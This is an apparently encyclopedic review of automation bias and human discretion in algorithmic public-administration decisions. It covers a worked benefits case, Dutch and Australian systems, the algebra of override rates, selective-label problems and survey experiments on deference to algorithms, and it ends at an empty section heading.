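# Automation bias and human discretion in algorithmic administrative decisions

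## How officials and automated recommendations share a decision

Public agencies use software to help decide individual cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit or how much home care an older person receives. The software applies an algorithm (a procedure that programmers wrote by hand or that a computer derived from past cases) to the facts on file and produces a recommendation, which may be a score, a category, a proposed decision or a drafted text. In many agencies, an official keeps the formal power to decide otherwise. This power is a form of administrative discretion, an official's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes when applying a general rule to a particular person. Automation bias, the tendency to defer unduly to a machine's output, may keep officials from using this power.

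### A claim from entry to appeal

An invented case shows the official's role. Hanna Brandt, a warehouse worker, receives a housing allowance, which stops in any month when her wages exceed 1,800 euros. Her employer pays her 1,200 euros on the first of each month. When 1 April falls on a Sunday, the bank credits her wages on Friday 30 March, so March shows two payments totalling 2,400 euros. A clerk enters both, and the software finds March above the limit and recommends that the agency reclaim that month's allowance. A benefits officer sees the total, the reason "income above limit" and buttons to approve or change the recommendation. Brandt's payslips are in an attached file. The officer approves, the system prints a notice, and Brandt appeals. Seven weeks later, a reviewer opens the payslips, sees that one payment was early, and restores the allowance.

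A discretion point is a step in a partly automated procedure at which a named official has the formal power to depart from the system's recommendation. Brandt's claim passes two of them, the benefits officer's decision and the reviewer's. The agency could add another before the notice goes out, for instance by letting a supervisor hold back any letter that reclaims money. The clerk could have changed the outcome by dating the second payment to April, but that step is not a discretion point because there is no recommendation to depart from. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. It matters a good deal to Brandt who makes it, because an override by the benefits officer would have spared her the notice, the appeal and seven weeks of worry about the money.

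### Four arrangements

Brandt's officer works under case-by-case approval, which means an official must accept or change each recommendation before the office issues a decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, described such decision aids as a large part of the use of artificial intelligence in public bodies, especially where the stakes are high and full automation seems inappropriate.

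Under full automation, software decides the case, and a person reviews it only if the citizen objects. The Netherlands moved its speeding fines to this model in 1990. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how roadside cameras photograph a number plate, police staff enter the data, and the computers of a central collection agency issue the fine. A driver can still appeal to the public prosecutor, but the prosecutor has less to decide than before because the new law fixed the amount of the fine regardless of circumstances. Under the old system, a missing road sign could lead to a lower fine.

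Flagged-case review lies between these two. The software settles most cases and passes a minority to officials. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had tagged a possible fraud risk or because the case crossed a border and the database lacked information. For income tax, computers handled about 90% of 11 million returns a year, which left roughly 1.1 million for officials. An official may have ample power over the cases the software passes on and none over the others. Brandt's claim would probably never reach an official, because her wage data are complete and the addition is correct, so a rule that searches for fraud or missing data would not flag it.

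In an input-only arrangement, an official supplies the facts but cannot change the result. Australia introduced this for home care in November 2025. An assessor completes the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that draws on up to 11 clinically validated tests, and an algorithm then sets the person's level of funded support. *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, includes the instructions to staff on overrides. Assessors may override the outcome to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but should not use the override to move someone from one ongoing home support level to another. The Aged Care Act formally leaves the decision to a human "assessment delegate", who determines the level by whatever method the rules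 prescribe. A named official therefore signs a decision she has no power to change, and there is no discretion point for the level of support.

The department built the algorithm on a trial of about 22,000 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, mainly to check whether they were fit to support a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its review excluded the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, so it is not evidence for or against the removal of the override in 2025. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

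The department now lets assessors reopen and amend a finished assessment, but *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, in The Medical Republic, reports that experts in the sector consider this a way around the real problem. An assessor who thinks a level is too low can look for an answer she recorded wrongly, but if all her answers were right, she can't change the level. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the administration of the system unreasonable, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported, and the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

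*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review of 21 empirical studies by Putri and Syahrina, uses a different classification, a scale from Boos that ranks systems by degree of automation. A "preparing" system only gives information; a "suggesting" system recommends and waits for approval; an "offloading" system acts unless a human intervenes; a "superseding" system acts without any human. Case-by-case approval is "suggesting" and full automation is "superseding". Flagged-case review resembles "offloading", except that the official usually cannot choose which cases to intervene in. The Australian arrangement fits the scale badly, because it counts as "superseding" for the level of support even though a trained assessor has met the client and answered every question on the form. The scale measures how far the machine acts by itself, but for holding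 officials responsible it is more useful to know which parts of a decision each official can change.

### How discretion moved into software design

Officials used to hold most of this power themselves. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account in 1980. His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. They develop routines because they have too little time and their rules cannot cover every case. Lipsky argued that these routines and decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis).

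Dutch student grants are the best-documented example of how computers changed the work of such officials. Before computers were introduced, the officers of the State Student Grants Department knew many of their applicants and judged each one individually. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

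The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automation then spread gradually, because automating one step forces an agency to standardise the step before it. A printed template requires fixed categories of decision, fixed categories require a standard method of assessment, and a standard method requires a set list of facts to collect. By the early 1980s the officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, "they merely pressed a button". A 1986 law replaced them with form processors, who typed in the students' answers and had no say in the result. From about 1996 the agency reorganised again, and students increasingly entered the data themselves. In less than two decades the office had gone from case-by-case approval to nearly full automation, without any explicit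 public debate on whether it should.

The people who designed the software took over choices that officers used to make, such as how to define income and how to apply a vague word in a statute. For Brandt, the decisive choice was made by whoever had the program count wages by the day of payment instead of the period of work. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency organised around such choices a "system-level bureaucracy". They call the intermediate stage, in which officials still handle cases but through on-screen templates and decision trees, "screen-level bureaucracy". They treat the designers' discretion chiefly as a problem of political control, because a designer's reading of the law applies to everyone at once and no parliament has voted on it. The designers of the grants system put one reading of the travel expenses rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that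 reading.

Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge real gains from automation. For example, a program cannot cut a student's grant because she can sew. But they worry about rigidity, because a fact for which the program has no field drops out of the decision, however much it matters. They also warn about the screen-level stage. Groothuis and Svensson, in a study published in 2000, found most errors where an expert system gave incomplete support, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may be worse than both the old caseworkers and the fully automated agency. One early study is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, but it does go against the common assumption that adding an official to an automated procedure can only make it safer.

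Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues found that the shift had gone further. Software developers at the Dutch fines agency were proposing new applications, and data analysts were searching tax records for patterns that could mark a return for inspection. Managers and ministers kept their formal authority and still had to approve each change. In legally complex fields, officials could still influence a result through what they entered into the system. Zouridis and colleagues also cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line discretion had become hidden but had not disappeared.

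This argument concerns large agencies that process thousands of standard cases, and it may not apply to social work or policing. Putri and Syahrina found that officials in employment services had lost the most discretion and police officers the least. But their sample contains four studies of employment services and one of policing, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the sectors.

### Automation bias and related terms

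Officials who have the formal power to override a recommendation may never use it. Researchers have several terms for the ways officials can misuse a recommendation, and the differences matter because they call for different remedies.

Automation bias is undue deference to an automated output, shown when a person ignores contrary information or does not look for it. The deference must be undue because there is nothing wrong with accepting a correct recommendation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divided the resulting errors into two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the software failed to flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the software's wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence. Brandt's officer made a commission error by approving the refusal even though the payslips were on file.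 If Brandt had also been entitled to a disability supplement, and the officer had overlooked it because the software never mentioned it, that would have been an omission error.

In Skitka's experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred in a simulated flight while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. The aid improved overall performance, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it, but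 it worsened performance when students were supposed to catch its mistakes. The students' task was very different from reading case files, so the results are not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect in a benefits office.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing it err. An officer who has seen three early-payday mistakes in a month may start to override correct refusals as well, and observers can mistake this for independent judgement.

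Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc derived the idea from research on how officials process information. They present it as a rival to automation bias, because officials follow the software's advice only when it agrees with what they already thought. If Brandt's officer opened the payslips for most claimants but accepted "income above limit" unchecked when the claimant had a foreign name, the procedure as a whole would discriminate, even though her overrides would be real and often correct.

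Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without examining the case, whatever the motive. The Dutch grants officers who pressed the button may have trusted the computer, or they may have had no time or encouragement to do anything else. Even an officer who thinks the software is poor can rubber-stamp its recommendations if her manager judges her by the number of files she closes.

### Judgement and responsibility

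How much a discretion point protects someone like Brandt depends on whether officials who can overrule the software judge the case themselves or defer to it. Approvals alone cannot show which they do, because an official who has checked a correct recommendation and one who has checked nothing will both approve it. Finding out requires some independent knowledge of which recommendations were wrong.

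Whether an official can fairly be held responsible for an outcome depends on what the discretion point contains. Brandt's officer had the formal power to change the result and could open the payslips with one click. If she also had time to read them and a manager who accepted overrides, it seems right that she should answer for the mistake. If the agency allowed her two minutes a case and gave her no reason to suspect an early payday, her approval mainly provides someone to blame. The legal standard of meaningful human involvement addresses a related problem by distinguishing a real human decision from formal approval of an automated one.

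Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines. They deny that artificial intelligence makes such sinks unavoidable, and blame design decisions in the institution as much as in the technology. Their conditions for a legitimate system include clear lines of human accountability and the ability of the people who work with it to verify that it functions correctly. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure whether officials who can verify a system actually do so, but it helps assign responsibility to the right person. An Australian assessor can fairly answer for the accuracy of what she records about a client, but the level of support that follows is the responsibility of those who designed the classification and those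 who withdrew her power to correct it.

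## Why officials may defer, and how deference can be measured

Brandt's officer approved a wrong recommendation even though she could have opened the payslips with one click. Researchers have proposed several causes for mistakes like hers, and each needs a different remedy. For example, more time per case will not help an officer who approves because she fears being blamed if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

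### Causes of deference

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc trace automation bias partly to what psychologists call "cognitive laziness", a reluctance to do demanding mental work such as searching for information and weighing it. An officer may press "approve", for example, to avoid checking payslips. If this reluctance is the cause, officers should defer more when it takes more steps to reach the evidence, and when an override creates extra work, such as giving written reasons on a form. The source of the advice should matter little, since an officer who wants to save effort would accept a colleague's note as readily as a computer's.

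The officer may instead believe that the software is better at the job than she is. If so, she should follow it more readily than she would follow a human expert who gave the same advice on the same file. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their test of automation bias on this comparison, so it can miss deference meant to save effort. Belief in the software may be especially strong where it applies legal rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers, and suggests that they may over-rely on it because they think it simply "implements the law" and so cannot suffer from biased data. The scenario is hypothetical, but it fits Brandt's case, where the addition was correct and the rule was real.

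According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often expect automation to be flawless and underestimate the reliability of aids that sometimes err. An officer who defers because she believes the algorithm is reliable should therefore defer much less after seeing a few mistakes, and she may develop algorithm aversion.

Officials may also defer because they feel less responsible for the decision. Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people detach themselves from the consequences of their actions. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, describes a related mechanism called diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task with co-workers or a machine unconsciously leave part of the responsibility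 to them. If this happens in a benefits office, officers should defer more when they never meet the claimant and when many people handle the file. They should defer less when they must justify their decisions, as participants did in a flight simulation that Cummings cites.

Cummings wrote mainly about weapons and medical devices, and much of the evidence on distance comes from soldiers and from Milgram's obedience experiments, so applying the idea to housing allowances is speculative. The buffer may also depend on how much choice people have. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) found that people overseeing a simulated drone felt less responsible for a crash when the software left them only one option. Whether they had two, four or six options made no difference. An officer who can either approve or change a decision may therefore well feel responsible, but that may not make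 her open the attachment.

Sometimes a conscientious officer has no time to check. Cummings gives an extreme example from the Iraq war, when operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and the system shot down two friendly aircraft. In an office, the more usual problem is competing tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. If time is the cause, officers should miss more errors in busy weeks and fewer when managers cut the caseload, whereas an officer who was saving effort would leave the payslips closed even in a quiet week.

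Unlike the other causes, unequal blame can lead an official to defer even after examining the case thoroughly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) formally models this logic with a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. Let a be the loss from detaining someone needlessly, b the loss from releasing someone who then offends or misses court, and p the judge's estimate of the chance that this will happen. The expected loss is pb from releasing and (1−p)a from detaining, so the judge should release whenever p is at most a/(a+b). If a wrongful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold is 25%.

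Now suppose the software recommends detention, and the judge would face extra blame, d, for a release that goes wrong because she went against the recommendation. She might face an audit or hostile press coverage. Her threshold falls to a/(a+b+d). If d is as large as a, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A judge who puts the risk at 22% after taking the recommendation into account will detain a person whom she would release if going against the software brought no extra blame. She has not overlooked anything and does not overrate the software, so training her to spot its mistakes would not change her decision.

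Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the information a recommendation gives judges from the protection it offers them against blame. Judges in Kentucky already had access to risk levels when a 2011 policy added recommendations based on them. If a recommendation only informs, adding one to a known risk level should change nothing. If it also protects the judge who follows it, recommendations of leniency should produce more lenient decisions, and they did. This fits the blame theory, although judges may also have read the recommendations as a statement of what the court system wanted. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures, which suggests that some approvals are calculated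 rather than careless.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which includes noticing that an output is wrong, and intervention, which requires the opportunity and the means to change it. Laziness, excessive belief in the system and lack of time mainly weaken monitoring, while fear of blame weakens intervention.

### What an override rate can show

The obvious statistic to collect is the override rate, and it is tempting to read a low one as proof of deference. Some simple algebra shows why that is a mistake. Take a yes-or-no decision, so that changing a wrong recommendation always produces the right outcome. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that officials override) and f the false override rate (the share of right recommendations that they override). Overrides of wrong recommendations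 then make up eh of all cases and overrides of right ones make up (1−e)f, which gives:

Override rate = eh + (1−e)f

The errors that remain after review are the wrong recommendations that officials let through and the right ones that they spoiled:

Final error rate = e(1−h) + (1−e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review reduces it by eh − (1−e)f, so accuracy improves only if eh exceeds (1−e)f.

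Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases and the software gets 1,000 of them wrong, so its error rate, e, is 10%. Three officials each review every case.

| Official | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 10% at random | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 8,200 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Overrides selectively | 300 | 250 | 50 | 9,200 |

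The official who overrides at random does the most damage, yet a manager could easily take her 10% override rate for good judgement because it matches the software's error rate. The selective official overrides only 3% of cases and misses 750 of the 1,000 errors, but her review is still worth having. The override rate alone would not distinguish her from an official who reached the same 3% by overriding 300 files at random, correcting 30 errors, introducing 270 and leaving 8,760 right decisions.

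A low override rate may also mean that the software is good. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect official overrides only 1%. Once someone has independently established the error rate, e, the override rate sets an upper limit on h, the share of errors that officials correct. If there are 1,000 errors and 300 overrides, officials corrected at most 300 errors, so at least 70% went uncorrected. That would be a serious finding, though it would not explain why officials missed them.

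The condition for useful review also becomes harder to meet as software improves. The ratio of h to f must exceed (1−e)/e, which is 9 when a tenth of the recommendations are wrong and 99 when a hundredth are. The selective official has an h of 25% and an f of about 0.56%, a ratio of 45. If better software makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and her rates stay the same, she corrects 25 errors and introduces 55. The agency then gets 9,870 decisions right, compared with 9,900 without her. This danger is practical, since *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override in detrimental ways.

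The condition is stricter still when there are more than two possible outcomes. An official who rightly rejects a recommended care level may choose another that is also wrong. If only a share q of her overrides of wrong recommendations produce the right outcome, review improves accuracy only when qeh exceeds (1−e)f.

In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, h is a hit rate and f is a false alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes how well a person can detect a signal from how willing she is to act on a suspicion, which helps to sort the causes of deference. An official who becomes more reluctant to override, perhaps from fear of blame, will make fewer good overrides and also fewer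 bad ones. If she instead has less time to read, she will catch fewer errors, but there is no reason to expect her false overrides to fall as well.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows why a study needs to count both the errors people miss and the correct answers they wrongly change. When the researchers made corrections more laborious, participants missed more errors but also wrongly changed fewer correct answers, and overall accuracy did not fall. Counting only the missed errors would have made the extra work look purely harmful.

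### Finding the right answers

To estimate h and f, a researcher must know what the software recommended, what the official decided, and what the right answer was for each case in a sample. Agencies normally record the recommendation and the decision. The right answer has to come from someone who has not seen the recommendation, because seeing it could sway that person too. Beck and colleagues warn that studies which measure quality by agreement between reviewers may overestimate quality when the same suggestion has influenced all the reviewers.

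The sample must also include approvals. An auditor who checked only the selective official's 300 overrides would find that 83% of them were right, but would not see the 750 errors among her 9,700 approvals. A random sample of 200 approvals would contain about 15 of these errors, enough for a rough estimate of h. Appeals are a poor substitute. Brandt appealed because the decision cost her money and she knew it was wrong, but a claimant whom the agency overpays has little reason to complain.

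Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting the errors themselves. Beck and colleagues asked people to check emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Experts had already established the correct values. Of the seven figures that counted towards the results, four were wrong, so e was 57%. At that error rate, review improves accuracy as long as h is more than three quarters of f. In an office where e is 10%, h must be more than nine times f. The same people, with the same h and f, could therefore improve on the software in the laboratory and make its results worse in the office. Their h and f might also differ between the two settings, since people probably search harder when they keep finding mistakes.

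Even an accurate estimate of h does not prove deference. Brandt's officer might have missed the early payment because nobody had uploaded the payslips. To show that the recommendation caused the error, a study needs similar officials who decide the same cases without it, as Skitka's flight experiment included students who had only the gauges. The time an official spends on a file is easier to record but harder to interpret. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong.

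### When the outcome never appears

The right answer in Brandt's case was in her payslips, but many recommendations rest on a prediction, and the decision itself may prevent anyone from learning whether the prediction was right. A court can see whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call this the selective label problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a researcher needs to score a prediction.

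The gap affects approvals and overrides differently. When the software recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant anyway, the defendant's behaviour provides evidence on whether the override was sound. When the judge follows the recommendation, there is no such evidence. For recommendations to release, researchers can check the approvals but not the overrides. They therefore cannot calculate either h or f from court records alone.

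Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record can give a wrong estimate, because judges may act on information that is not in the file. Suppose a judge sees 100 people whose files look identical and releases 60, of whom 12, or 20%, miss their court date. Applying the same rate to the 40 she detained gives another 8. But if she detained them because of something that was not in the file, such as a remark about leaving the country, the true number could be 25. If she was reacting to an irrelevant detail, such as a sullen manner, 8 may be about right. The records alone allow any number from 0 to 40, so between 12 and 52 of the original 100 would have missed court if all had been released.

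*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this problem formally. When the decision-maker may see more than the records contain, its method gives only partial results, comparable to the range from 12 to 52. An exact figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, release is unrelated to how they would behave. In practice, this means assuming that whatever else the judge noticed had no predictive value. That may be acceptable in a study of the algorithm alone, but in a study of discretion it rules out in advance the contribution the judge might make.

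Random assignment of cases offers a better solution. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges. When cases are assigned randomly, the behaviour of defendants released by a lenient judge shows how some of those detained by a stricter judge would have behaved. The method provides no such evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate several possibilities for them.

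The problem also arises outside courts. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it is pervasive wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. For instance, a benefits agency that investigates only the claims its software flags for fraud will not learn how much fraud there was among the rest.

Observed outcomes also need careful interpretation. A rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in records of missed court dates. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, either. If the threshold for release is a risk below 25%, a judge is right to release defendants whose risk is 20%, even though one in five of them will fail to appear or commit an offence.

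### Where the law asks for more than accuracy

Accuracy gives every error equal weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will is more than 95% accurate but useless. They regard the choice of a risk threshold as normative because it determines how many people the state will detain needlessly to prevent one offence. Whether the selective official's 200 additional correct decisions are an improvement also depends on how much each error matters. If her 250 corrections each recovered a few euros and her 50 new errors each cost a family its rent, most people would prefer the official who never overrides.

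A decision may also serve aims that the software does not account for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge ordinarily considers retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so a researcher who scores the judge's sentences only as predictions of reoffending will count some proper decisions as mistakes.

The difficulty is greatest where the law requires a judgement of fairness or hardship. Suppose Brandt really had earned too much in March but had already spent the allowance on rent, and the law let the officer waive repayment in cases of undue hardship. Two careful officers could look at the same bank statements and disagree about whether to grant the waiver. Researchers could still check whether the officer got the income right and considered the rent, but they could not calculate e, h or f for the waiver decision because there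 is no agreed answer.

Researchers can measure how far a recommendation sways decisions even when no choice is objectively correct. Lee, Alvero and colleagues did this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of admissions at a selective American university, where officers weigh essays, grades and circumstances. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. If officers deferred to the score, applicants should have done better when the more favourable one was shown. On average, showing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference, even where the two models disagreed substantially.

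This method works without knowing which decisions were correct, so it cannot show whether the officers' decisions were fair, or whether they were ignoring a score that deserved some weight. The university introduced the scores to help officers allocate their attention, and the scores did not automatically admit or reject anyone. Officers might respond quite differently to a proposed decision they could accept with one click.

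## Controlled experiments with officials and other decision-makers

Experiments allow researchers to show a doubtful recommendation to randomly chosen participants and compare their decisions with those of the others, which agencies seldom do with real claims. However, most participants judge low-stakes cases, and many have never worked as officials.

### Early experiments

The earliest work, now mainly of historical interest, comes from aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the flight simulation described earlier, in which students often followed an automated aid's wrong instructions. Later studies also found automation bias in healthcare, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that researchers had not investigated it in public offices.

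The first experiments on public decisions were based on American pretrial hearings. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave lay participants details of arrests and asked them to predict reoffending, showing only some of them an algorithmic risk assessment. Participants followed the assessment more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In a similar experiment the same year, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that participants did not significantly change their predictions in response to the algorithm, even when they received feedback showing its high accuracy or were paid for correct predictions.

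Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see two gaps in these pretrial experiments. None compared the algorithm with a human adviser, so any expert-looking number might have had the same influence. They also gave participants no separate evidence that contradicted the score, so the experiments could not test whether participants would ignore such evidence out of deference to the score.

### Advice from an algorithm and from human experts

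Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed three Dutch survey experiments to fill both gaps. Each participant acted as a board member of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

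The teachers' scores were always 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst evaluation and in some versions had the best. Participants had to choose between dismissing the teacher with the lowest score and the one with the bad evaluation. The researchers based this design on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record.

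They ran the task with 605 Dutch citizens in February 2020, another 904 in March 2020 and 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so citizens are more suitable participants than they may seem. The table shows the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent.

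| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from human experts | Lowest scorer has a Dutch name | Lowest scorer has a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the experts at nearly the same rate (11.1% and 10.5% across the two citizen surveys), so this comparison revealed no automation bias. The odds ratio (the odds of following the algorithm divided by the odds of following the experts) was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. This interval does not rule out a modest effect. At its upper end, about 15% of citizens would follow the algorithm when 10.5% follow the experts.

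Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the experts, with an odds ratio of 0.54. The participants came from a government-run survey panel, and 41% of those invited took part. They were on average nine years older than the Dutch civil service as a whole, and a smaller share were women, but the researchers found no sign that age or gender changed the effect. The researchers attribute the result to a political scandal that peaked just before the survey.

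### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applications for childcare benefits, and nationality was one of its criteria. Employees then reviewed the flagged applications by hand, sometimes after asking the family for more information. Despite this review, the authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and made them repay their benefits, which for some came to tens of thousands of euros. Families went bankrupt or broke up, and many people's mental health suffered. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

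The civil servants began receiving their survey on 2 February. Asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them named the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the researchers' explanation but does not strongly support it, because a group of 498 is too small to reveal a moderate difference, and civil servants who follow news about algorithms may have been more sceptical of them even before the scandal.

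The scandal is also relevant to selective adherence, which the researchers tested by changing a teacher's name. For half the participants in the second citizen survey and the civil servants' survey, the lowest-scoring teacher was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Citizens dismissed her more often than a teacher with a Dutch name and the same score (12.3% versus 8.6%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as selective adherence to both kinds of advice.

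The evidence for this is thin. The difference is significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.08). It also loses significance when participants who had not read the task properly are excluded, though that makes the sample smaller. Most of the difference comes from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% dismissed El Amrani and 6.2% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name. When the score came from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms make people less prejudiced. But the gap of one percentage point in the algorithm group is little direct evidence that people adhere selectively to algorithms.

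Civil servants did the opposite and dismissed El Amrani less often, by 5.0% to 8.3%. Their professional training might explain this, or they might have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with government links. The researchers think it more likely that the scandal had made them genuinely alert to discrimination, but do not know how long such an effect lasts. The researchers had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal, so the figures fit all three explanations.

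Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also treat the scandal as a real case of selective adherence, in which officials accepted the algorithm's flags because they matched a stereotype. That may be right, but officials who already distrusted families with dual nationality would have treated them harshly without any algorithm, and the ruling against the officials' own investigations is equally consistent with this explanation. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing how the same officials treated similar families whom the algorithm had not flagged.

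### Deference to both sources

Finding that people followed the algorithm and the experts at equal rates does not prove that they judged for themselves. If 80% of participants had followed the algorithm and 80% the experts, the comparison would have shown no automation bias, even though participants would have deferred heavily to both.

The rates in the Dutch surveys rule this out, because no more than 12% of people followed the score from either source. Another 6% to 11% dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so some of the people who seemed to follow the score may just have been choosing carelessly.

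Still, the surveys tested only part of what automation bias means. The contrary evaluation appeared beside the score in the same table, so participants could hardly ignore it and never had to look for it, whereas Brandt's officer had to open an attachment. People who defer to save effort have no reason to do so when the evidence is already in front of them, but they might defer when it is a few clicks away.

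This may also help explain why Skitka's students deferred so much more. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in aviation and healthcare have learned to trust automation through long use of reliable systems. That is plausible for pilots, but Skitka tested students on a system that was new to them. Her students also had to manage a second task, whereas the Dutch participants only had to read a single table, so workload seems at least as good an explanation as trust.

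It is also unclear whether the people who went against the score were right. They had read that the score was 95% accurate but had no such figure for the personnel officer's evaluation, so anyone who believed the figure had good reason to follow the score. Between 77% and 89% of participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation, which could reflect sound judgement or undue distrust of a number, whoever produced it. The teachers were invented and had no future performance, so there is no right answer from which to calculate a detection rate or a false override rate.

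### Catching wrong advice

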